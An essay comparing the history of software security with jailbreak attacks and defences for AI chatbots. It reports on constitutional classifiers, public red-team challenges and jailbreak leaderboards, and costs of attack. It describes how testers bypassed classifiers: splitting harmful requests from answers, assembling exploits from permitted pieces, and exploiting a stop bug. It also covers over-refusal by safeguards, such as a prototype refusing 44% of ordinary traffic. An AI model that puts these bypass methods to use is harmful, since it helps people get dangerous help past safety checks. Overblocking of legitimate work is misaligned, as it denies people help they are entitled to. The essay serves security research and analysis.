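Early antivirus programs searched files for signatures, which are sequences of bytes taken from known malware. This was fast and caused few false alarms, but a new virus could spread until an analyst had examined it and the company had sent out a signature. Around 1990, virus writers began to use polymorphic code, which scrambles itself differently in every copy and leaves no fixed sequence to search for. Antivirus companies responded by running suspicious files briefly in a simulated computer. A polymorphic virus had to unscramble itself before it could do anything, which let the scanner find the signature. Virus writers then learned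 to make viruses that detected the simulation or waited until the scanner gave up.

Behavioural detection relies on what a program does. If a program starts encrypting hundreds of documents, it is probably ransomware, even if no analyst has seen it before. But a legitimate encryption tool may do the same, so a stricter rule catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. Attackers also adapted by working more slowly, or by using administrative tools already on the computer, which the owner had good reason to keep.

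Cloud reputation adds information about a file's history. The antivirus program looks up on its maker's servers how many other computers have the file, when it first appeared and who published it. This makes polymorphic code a liability for attackers, because a file that exists on only one computer is suspicious for that reason alone, but new programs from small companies look suspicious too. Attackers can also exploit someone else's good reputation. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had hidden malicious code in official updates from the software company SolarWinds. As many as 18,000 customers had installed the updates.

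Before most of this happened, Cohen had proved that no detector could be perfect. Each new defence still made some easy and popular trick much less effective, and the remaining attackers had to do more work or accept more risk of discovery. The main drawback for defenders was more false alarms. AI developers face a similar trade-off when they decide how readily a classifier should block a request.

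### What zero-day counts measure

Google has counted zero-days that attackers used against real targets since mid-2014.

| Year | Zero-days counted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 28 | Stone |
| 2020 | 25 | Stone |
| 2021 | 58, later raised to 69 | Stone; Google |
| 2022 | 41 | Google |
| 2023 | 100 | Charrier and colleagues |
| 2024 | 78 | Charrier and colleagues |
| 2025 | 90 | Charrier and colleagues |

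It is tempting to conclude that attackers are winning, since the 2025 figure is more than three times the 2020 one. But researchers can count only the zero-days that somebody has detected and made public. If attackers use U zero-days in a year, defenders detect a fraction d of them, and someone discloses a fraction p of those, the published count is

N = U × d × p.

A change in N could come from any of the three. If attackers use 50% more zero-days but the share that defenders detect falls by a third, the count stays the same.

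Stone attributes most of the increase, from 25 zero-days to 58, to better detection and disclosure. The number of people and organisations credited with reporting zero-days rose from 10 to 20, and software makers found 17 in their own products, up from 5. Apple and Google's Android team had also just begun to state in their security notices when attackers had used a flaw. Without those statements, Stone estimates, the public would probably not have known about at least 12 of the 58.

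The total also depends on who is counting, so the table doesn't form a single consistent series. For 2021, the security company Mandiant counted 80 zero-days, while Google first counted 58. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gave 41 for 2022 and warned against treating the 40% drop from the previous year as a clear success. In 2023 Google moved the programme from one team to another. Charrier and colleagues now place every year from 2021 to 2025 between 60 and 100, which means at least 60 for 2022.

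Better defences can increase the zero-day count. When a phone's protections force attackers to combine three vulnerabilities instead of one, a single attack adds three to the total. Charrier and colleagues give this as one reason mobile zero-days rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Another is that researchers more often recovered the whole chain of vulnerabilities, where earlier they had sometimes found only one part. The count also weights a flaw used against one dissident the same as one used against hundreds of companies, and it omits attacks that people abandoned as too difficult.

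Memory errors made up 39 of the 58 zero-days in 2021, or 67%, and roughly 35% of the 90 in 2025, or about 32. Their number fell only slightly, while other flaws rose from 19 to about 58. The two reviews used different methods, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of change. Attackers seem to have added new targets faster than they gave up old ones. Almost half of the 2025 zero-days were in products for businesses, and about half of those were in security and networking equipment.

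Attackers also seem to have had little need to invent new techniques, which suggests that defences were not strong everywhere. Stone considered only two of the 58 zero-days of 2021 new, and the rest resembled flaws and methods that were already public. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, had likewise found that a quarter of the zero-days of 2020 were closely related to vulnerabilities already disclosed. However, familiar techniques may be the easiest to detect, so the sample could make attackers look less inventive than they are.

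### Large differences between platforms

The first premise is true of the software most people use, if the attackers include intelligence agencies and companies that sell spyware to governments. Szekeres and colleagues concluded in 2013 that attackers could defeat every protection then in common use, and attackers have since succeeded against all the major operating systems and browsers. Whether the premise holds for ordinary criminals depends heavily on the platform.

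Apple states that the iPhone has never suffered a successful, widespread malware attack, and that the only system-level attacks it observes come from spyware that costs millions of dollars and targets very few people. Apple has an interest in saying so, and the claim depends on what counts as "successful". In 2015 a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools put malicious code into popular apps, which people downloaded from the official store. According to Calif, exploit kits for iPhones had also leaked by May 2026, which may give more people access to expensive methods. Even so, iPhone users never experienced anything like the years when visiting the wrong web page could infect an ordinary Windows computer.

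The attacks also differ in sophistication. In 2021 a spyware company's customers could take over an iPhone by sending a message that the victim did not have to open. Google's researchers considered the exploit one of the most technically sophisticated they had seen. Charrier and colleagues describe much cruder attacks in 2025 on business networking equipment, which often lacked checks on input. Some attackers got in through SQL injection, although it is preventable. Most of this equipment also can't run the monitoring software that would reveal an intruder, so the review's count of 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of company networks is probably too low.

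Counts by company do not measure these differences, because some companies sell many more kinds of software than others, and a company that looks harder for attacks on its products will find more of them. SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft, which sells many more kinds of software than Cisco, accounted for 25 of the 2025 zero-days, Google for 11, Apple for 8 and Cisco for 4. Win32k, a part of Windows that draws windows and handles input, shows how much one component can improve. It accounted for 75% of the Windows zero-days in 2019. Six of the eight Win32k zero-days that year didn't work on the latest version of Windows 10, where Microsoft had been restricting access to the component. By 2021, with older versions going out of use, Win32k's share was down to 20%, and attackers had moved on to other parts of Windows.

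A more accurate version of the premise is that no widely used platform has kept out every well-funded attacker, but some have kept out nearly everyone else. If the same is true of AI models, somebody will always find a jailbreak, but it remains unclear whether that will take a spyware company's budget or a few hours of someone's spare time.

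## Attack and defence in jailbreaks since 2022

The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that jailbreak defence resembles software defence in the respects that shaped software's history. Jailbreaks have been recorded for only a few years, but that is long enough to see whether the same cycle has begun, with attackers finding ways round new defences.

### From altered images to chatbots

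Researchers were attacking AI systems years before the first popular chatbot. In 2013 they found that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make a recognition system misidentify it, and they called such images adversarial examples. Many defences followed, and most did well against the attacks known at the time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and their new attacks broke six completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the inventors had already tried attacks tailored to their own defences.

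Early software defences were more effective than many of the early defences for image classifiers. Stack canaries had limits, but they continued to stop the buffer overflows they were designed to stop. Many of the image defences stopped almost no attacks once attackers knew how the defences worked, because they had made harmful alterations to images harder to find with the usual search methods but had not eliminated them.

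OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users were soon trading jailbreaks online. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave two reasons why refusal training fails. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can write a request that puts these aims in conflict. A model also learns to understand text in many more forms than its refusal training covers, so it may answer a harmful request written in a form it never learned to refuse.

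Greater capability alone does not solve either problem. Xander Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that capability benchmark scores account for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Published defences for chatbots fared much like those for images. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), and their adaptive attacks got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

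### Classifiers trained from written rules

The best-documented attempt to do better is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It focused on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with nearly all of them.

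The researchers began with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what kinds of content to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of household chemicals but block help with purifying restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers to fit each rule, so every example was already labelled. The researchers used software to translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they prompted a model to invent more attacks. They also added many harmless requests so that the classifiers would not learn to block chemistry in general. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

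They trained two language models as classifiers on this material. The input classifier checks the request before the chatbot answers. The output classifier checks the answer as the chatbot writes it, estimating at each word how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The chatbot keeps its refusal training, so an attacker has to get past three layers.

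Anthropic then paid people to attack a prototype, a practice known as red-teaming. It invited 405 people, and the 183 who took an active part spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports succeeded. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best participant got answers to six of the ten questions, even with all of that person's methods combined.

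Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate how much such partial success helps an attacker. If a weapon takes N steps and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting detailed answers to every step is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. In practice the steps aren't independent and an attacker can fill some gaps from a textbook, so the figure is only an illustration.

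One reported jailbreak looked like a complete success until Anthropic found that the chatbot had kept writing briefly after the output classifier signalled a stop. This was an ordinary programming bug that Anthropic could fix like any other. AI safeguards are software, so they have the usual software vulnerabilities as well as ones specific to AI.

The prototype, however, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too many for a commercial product. Cohen had warned in 1984 that cautious rules could make a system useless, and here they nearly did. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version, with smaller classifiers trained on more examples of harmless content, and tested it on questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38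 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was too few to rule out chance. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The prototype had withstood 3,000 hours of attack by people, and the usable version hardly ever refused an innocent request, but at that point no system had done both. The usable version had been tested only on a fixed set of prompts. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once within 67 tries, though one success would not amount to a universal jailbreak.

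### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic put a chatbot guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got the chatbot to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

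The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate users who kept triggering them, though it could have done so in a real attack. But a serious attacker could take much longer than the week participants had. Like a winning entry at Pwn2Own, the universal jailbreak showed that the defence would not stop every attacker, but it did not show that an ordinary user could get through.

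### The second generation

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first had testers attack the older design for longer. The testers found four universal jailbreaks, mostly by exploiting the separation between the input and output classifiers. A request and its answer could each look harmless alone, although anyone who saw both would have recognised the danger. StackGuard's designers had also overlooked a way round their defence.

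The remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It made successful attacks rarer but took 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this by checking in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers the chatbot already produces internally as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this adds roughly 1% to the compute used.

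Cunningham and colleagues tested each design with paid attackers. They classed a flaw as high-risk if a single method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if the method worked on all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
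| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The trend is encouraging, but it rests on small counts. If the final system were as weak as the oldest design, testers would find between three and four high-risk flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would find one or none. The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for greater robustness.

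Paid testers may find no universal jailbreak in a system that has one. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, with substantial effort and automated tools. About 1,700 hours of paid testing on the final system can't rule out the same outcome. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had helped both companies address them. Davies reports jailbreaks of every frontier model tested, although the attacks had become significantly harder.

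A successful attack may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to a model taking a hard multiple-choice science test, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A novice who gets past the safeguard might therefore receive wrong instructions and have no way to notice. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce accuracy less.

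### Results from 2026

In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four companies' models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and experts assembled another 500. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyberattacks.

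| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-assembled attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

More than three-quarters of the expert attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal by this definition. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Stone had also found little new in the zero-days of 2021.

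Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's replies and have broken most earlier defences. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts implies, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of random combinations of these components would work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is weak evidence of how either model would withstand an attacker who learns from each refusal. FAR.AI calls the test a floor, not a certificate of safety.

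Fable 5 had needed repairs before that test. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that someone claimed a jailbreak soon after the model's launch in June, and that Anthropic disputed that it was real. A jailbreak technique also prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model was back by 1 July with a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one attack, which the classifier's designers already knew about.

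Anthropic released the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. The accompanying safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), covers both the model's general willingness to refuse and the extra protection around cyberattacks, which readers can easily confuse.

To test general refusal, Anthropic sent the model plainly harmful requests, without jailbreaks, in sixteen policy areas and seven languages, with the production classifiers switched off. The model gave a harmless response 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.9% for Fable 5. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer website, the model's rate was 99.5%. Many of the failures were answers to questions about illegal drugs, in which the model declined the explicit request and then gave practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic counted these answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use.

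In long conversations, the model also sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and reviewers found it somewhat more open than its predecessor to harmful requests framed as legitimate.

For cyberattacks, the classifiers were on and the testers were trying to defeat them:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
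- 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan used an automated attacker that had learned from many earlier attacks. It got useful information for 2 of 200 questions, both on topics with legitimate as well as harmful uses.

Trajectory Labs made some progress by dividing a task into requests that Anthropic's policy permits. In four sessions it obtained a working exploit after a weaker AI model assembled the pieces or supplied the part that aimed the attack. Glukhov and colleagues had predicted that users could build forbidden output from permitted parts. A stricter classifier would help only by also blocking innocent programming questions. Anthropic concludes that jailbreaking these safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

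### Why narrow protection works better

The strongest results all concern a few kinds of harm. Developers can define these more precisely than harm in general, concentrate their training data on them, and accept more mistaken refusals, because few users ask about subjects like nerve agents. If they applied the same strictness to drugs, politics and mental health, they would refuse many people with good reasons to ask.

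Even safeguards limited to a narrow area can block too much legitimate work. For this reason, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5's classifiers blocked by about 85% in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology. FAR.AI ran its test in July, so its result for biological weapons applies to the stricter version.

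Protection in one area does not automatically spread to others. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Their experts had found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and found none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly or worse in the other four areas. The same thing had happened in Windows when Microsoft restricted access to Win32k.

### How far the two records match

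Jailbreak defence has followed a pattern familiar from software security. Each classifier design blocked most existing attacks, testers found attacks it missed, and the next design blocked those. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak costs over a hundred times more for the best-defended models it tested than for the worst. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports that an old public jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model whose released copies nobody can patch.

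Some experts have become more hopeful about defence. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* introduces Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, as someone who spent a decade on attacks of this kind and until recently doubted that effective defences against misuse were possible. The history of software security gives some support to both the hope and the doubt, since mitigations were worth having but attackers eventually got around nearly all of them.

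The record of jailbreaks is far shorter than that of software security. Anthropic traces this type of attack back more than ten years, but public jailbreaks of chatbots date from late 2022 and large tests of classifiers only from 2025. The published history of classifiers also comes mostly from one company and covers two generations of one design, whereas the software record covers many companies, several kinds of attack and decades in which critics could see which defences lasted.

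The AI measurements are better in one respect, because Cunningham and colleagues know how many attempts failed and can calculate a success rate, unlike researchers who count zero-days. But what counts as a success is much less certain than in software. An exploit either takes over the machine or doesn't, whereas testers of safeguards have to decide how much detail makes an answer harmful and how many such answers make a jailbreak universal. Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of requests in an area, while Cunningham and colleagues require it on all eight questions, so a method could be universal in one paper and only high-risk in the other. Automatic graders also make mistakes, and the one in the public challenge refused to grade about 1% of submissions.

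Measurements of real misuse have the same weakness as the zero-day count. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method in which the model checks each conversation for signs of harm. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of the most serious, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. These percentages do not reveal jailbreaks that both systems miss. Since June, the method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, so earlier counts must have been too low.

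Outside testing of AI models may become scarcer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, helped test Anthropic's classifiers. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, press reports in September suggested that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test its new models. Software security researchers rarely need a company's permission, because they can buy a product such as a phone and attack it at home.

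The attackers in the published tests were also weaker than those in the software record. Most were freelancers or small contracted firms working for hours or weeks, and the top prize in the public challenge was $20,000. They had far less money than a spyware company and far less time than the five years Apple gave its own attackers. Powerful attackers are interested in AI. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which suspected state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool to attempt intrusions at about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. But no public test measures how long the newest classifiers would hold up against a government that devoted a year to breaking them.

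A few years of data establish that attackers adapt, because separate groups have shown it against dozens of defences for images and text. The data also make it reasonable to expect that skilled people will eventually get past any current safeguard, and that good engineering can stop the attacks anyone can find on a forum. They cover too short a period to show whether defenders' gains will last once attackers have studied the same design for a decade. In 1992, four years after the Morris worm, the record of software security showed patches and more buffer overflows, and StackGuard did not appear until five years later.

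## The cost of an attack as a measure of defence

When no defence keeps out every attacker, security engineers often compare defences by how much it costs to get past them. An attack takes skill, time and money, and the attacker risks getting caught. Roughly,

C = wt + m + rL,

where t is the hours of work, w the hourly pay of someone skilled enough to do it, m any other spending, r the chance of getting caught and L what the attacker would then lose. Someone who wants $200 worth of free theatre tickets won't work for three days and risk prosecution to get them, even if the booking form still has its flaw. The defence has worked against that person, although it is nowhere near worst-case security.

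A success rate alone doesn't measure how much effort or money a successful attack takes. If 1% of attempts succeed, the defence is strong when each attempt costs $1,000 but weak when each takes a second. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on jailbreaks spread over several messages, therefore divides the average effort per attempt by the success rate. If an attempt takes two minutes and 4% succeed, each success takes 50 minutes on average. If half the attempts would succeed on an undefended model, each success would take four minutes, so the defence makes a jailbreak take 12.5 times as long.

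### Microsoft's argument from cost

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, argue that AI developers should aim to raise the cost of an attack, ideally well beyond what the attacker would gain. Their team at Microsoft had attacked more than a hundred AI products by October 2024. They consider it unrealistic to expect technology alone to guarantee safety, since people make mistakes and a well-funded enough attacker can exploit them. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an answer, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Refusal training can make that prompt hard to find but can't ensure that none exists. Repeated rounds of attack and repair can raise the cost of an attack, and so can laws that punish attackers or require companies to follow good security practice.

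Bullwinkel and colleagues' experience suggests that most jailbreaks took little effort in early 2025. Simple attacks often worked as well as methods that need heavy computation and full access to the model, and handwritten jailbreaks circulated on forums much more widely than computer-generated ones. They think real attackers avoid the more demanding methods because simple ones are enough. If so, the rarity of sophisticated attacks isn't evidence that safeguards would stop them.

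Bullwinkel and colleagues expect engineers to largely mitigate prompt injection but not eliminate it, as they have with buffer overflows. They base this judgement on experience and don't support it with measured attack costs. Raising the cost of an attack also deters thieves better than people who want to cause mass deaths. A thief gives up when the attack costs more than the loot is worth, but a terrorist may continue until the money or skill runs out.

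### What brokers pay for exploits

Some attack costs in software are public because a few of the brokers who buy zero-day exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, publish what they will pay. According to Security Affairs' *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*, the broker Zerodium at first offered up to $80,000 for an attack through Chrome. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which compiled public price lists in early 2026, lists $2 million to $3 million for Chrome at a rival broker, Crowdfense. That is at least 25 times as much, although the newer price is for a complete exploit chain and the older one may have covered less.

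Phone exploits have also become more expensive. The table combines figures from Fortune (2016), Paganini (2019) and TrendAI.

| Year and broker | Top offer for iPhone | Top offer for Android |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, Zerodium | $1.5 million | $200,000 |
| 2019, Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| 2024, Crowdfense | $5–7 million | $5 million |

In 2016, Zerodium tripled its offer for iPhone exploits from $500,000 to $1.5 million, compared with $200,000 for Android exploits. Its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, justified the gap by saying that sophisticated iPhone exploits were about 7.5 times harder to achieve. But the ratio of the two prices is exactly 7.5, so his estimate of difficulty may just be that ratio.

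By 2019 Android exploits were worth more than iPhone exploits. If prices depended only on difficulty, Android would have had to become about nine times harder to attack, relative to the iPhone, in three years. CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) suggests that Android's security was improving and that the release of a new Android version probably raised prices too. But Zerodium cut its offer for some iPhone exploits "in accordance with market trends", which sounds more like supply and demand than a change in Apple's defences.

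Rich buyers can raise the price of an exploit even when the software hasn't changed. ForkLog attributes part of the increase to new brokers with much more money than Zerodium. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, has offered up to $20 million for phone exploits, and CPO Magazine suggests that the Russian government might overpay to see especially good exploits first. SecurityWeek reports another explanation from Operation Zero's chief executive, who said that its rivals were probably paying more than their public lists showed.

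Secrecy makes such claims hard to check. When Bekrar published Zerodium's first price list, he joked that the first rule of the business was never to discuss prices. A price list also works as an advertisement, attracting sellers and journalists whether or not the broker ever pays the top price. Press reports conflict too. Security Affairs gives Zerodium's early iPhone price as $150,000, while Fortune gives $500,000 for the offer that Zerodium tripled.

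The price of an exploit can also fall as security improves. ForkLog reports that faster updates by Apple and Google have shortened the useful life of exploits. An exploit that costs $6 million and works for two years gives its buyer access for $250,000 a month. If faster updates cut its life to four months, a buyer might pay only $4 million for it, but continuous access would cost $1 million a month, four times as much.

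Large price differences are still informative. A tenfold difference probably reflects some difference in difficulty, whereas a 25% difference could have many causes. TrendAI finds that exploits for devices at the edge of company networks sell for much less than phone exploits, and Charrier and colleagues found crude attacks succeeding on these edge devices in 2025. According to CPO Magazine, each vulnerability in a phone exploit chain might once have sold for good money by itself.

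AI may soon make the older prices obsolete by reducing the skill needed to write an exploit. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra got full marks on a test in which it had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had learned about some of these flaws in training. On flaws disclosed after its training data ended, the model did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two zero-days in the process.

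### Bounties

Software makers also pay for exploits to fix the flaws. In October 2025 Apple raised its top bounty to $2 million, plus bonuses, for exploit chains like those in commercial spyware. A researcher might accept the bounty over a broker's higher offer because the sale is clearly legal and the flaw gets fixed.

AI developers pay far less. The top prize in Anthropic's public challenge was $20,000. OpenAI announced a public bounty for a universal jailbreak when it released GPT-5.5 in April, according to F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). A developer without rival buyers can set a low prize, and many participants enjoy the contest or want the reputation, so the hundredfold difference between Apple's top bounty and Anthropic's doesn't mean that jailbreaks are a hundred times easier to find. At $50 an hour, the 3,700 hours that people put into Anthropic's challenge would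 have cost $185,000.

### Expert hours per jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares tests for biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

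This is a sample of two models. The experts broke the first with a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. Part of the fortyfold increase therefore comes from the difference between looking up an attack and creating one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar jailbreak.

Davies, who presented the same comparison in a talk, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It varies greatly within a single model. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

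The 2026 results concern cyberattacks, so they don't extend the series for biology. In April, OpenAI reported that the institute had spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was better. For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI describes several rounds of attack and repair. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

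OpenAI had given the institute the exact wording of its policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on what the classifiers flagged. Real attackers have none of this, so the same work would take them longer. The hours also exclude the years the experts had already spent learning to attack models.

A different method gives a very different cost. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding one for GPT-5.6 Sol by random search would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists. But ten hours of an expert's time at $300 an hour costs $3,000. Both figures can be correct, because the first is the cost of trying fixed combinations with FAR.AI's tools and the second is the cost of skilled people who adapt to what they see and, in this case, had inside information.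 Any quoted cost of attack should therefore specify the attacker.

Spending more on an attack does not always find more jailbreaks. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks while its safeguards were on, and none after repairs. That search would have cost over $700,000 at $1 an hour, yet experts at the UK AI Security Institute kept finding jailbreaks within hours. But automation is improving. In February 2026 the institute announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so some work that now takes an expert may later take only computing time.

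Developers seem to be making simple attacks harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and every request that wasn't refused succeeded, an attacker would need an average of about 12 attempts per success, up from 2.4. However, the figures cover only a fixed set of attacks.

### Choosing the cheapest model

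A spy who wants to read a journalist's messages has to break into that journalist's phone, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon can use any model able to provide them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5, and $24 for cyberattacks alone, while Timm and colleagues give $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Grok 4.5 can do the job, it makes no difference to the attacker that breaking a stronger safeguard costs $14,000. High costs on the best-defended models matter most for tasks that weaker models can't do.

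This advantage doesn't last, because developing a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay the spread of a dangerous ability and give governments and others time to prepare. On this view, a delay of months makes the safeguards worthwhile, even if an attacker eventually gets the same help elsewhere.

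### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak costs more than it appears to if the answers it produces are wrong. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss as

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before,

where "before" means the original model without refusals and "after" means the jailbroken one, counting only the attempts in which the jailbreak worked. Correct answers to dangerous questions are hard to verify, so the experiments include models made to refuse harmless questions, such as school mathematics problems. The researchers jailbreak these models and mark the answers.

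Under this formula, the two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tested on a science exam had taxes of about 34% and 57%. But the best attacks barely reduce quality. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the hacking tasks under OpenAI's strongest automated jailbreak and 83.6% without it, a tax of less than 1%. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its universal jailbreaks get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The tax may protect against amateurs with clumsy methods, but developers can't count on it to stop experts or anyone who copies their methods.

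### What a ban adds

OpenAI may suspend or ban accounts whose requests look dangerous. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could add to the cost of an attack. Suppose each attempt has a 4% chance of success and a 20% chance of getting the account banned, and otherwise changes nothing. Let P be the chance of succeeding before a ban. The attacker either succeeds at once or, 76% of the time, is back at the start, so

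P = 0.04 + 0.76P, which gives P = 0.04 / 0.24 ≈ 17%.

Without bans, a patient attacker would succeed eventually. With them, five out of six attackers who have one account fail.

With ten independent accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. An attacker with unlimited accounts still needs an average of 25 attempts for each success, the same as without bans, but loses an average of five accounts in the process. Replacing them is a nuisance if each account needs only a new email address. If each needs a verified identity, the attacker must obtain identity documents for five people. If the developer can link all ten accounts to the same person and closes them together, the chance of success falls back to about 17%.

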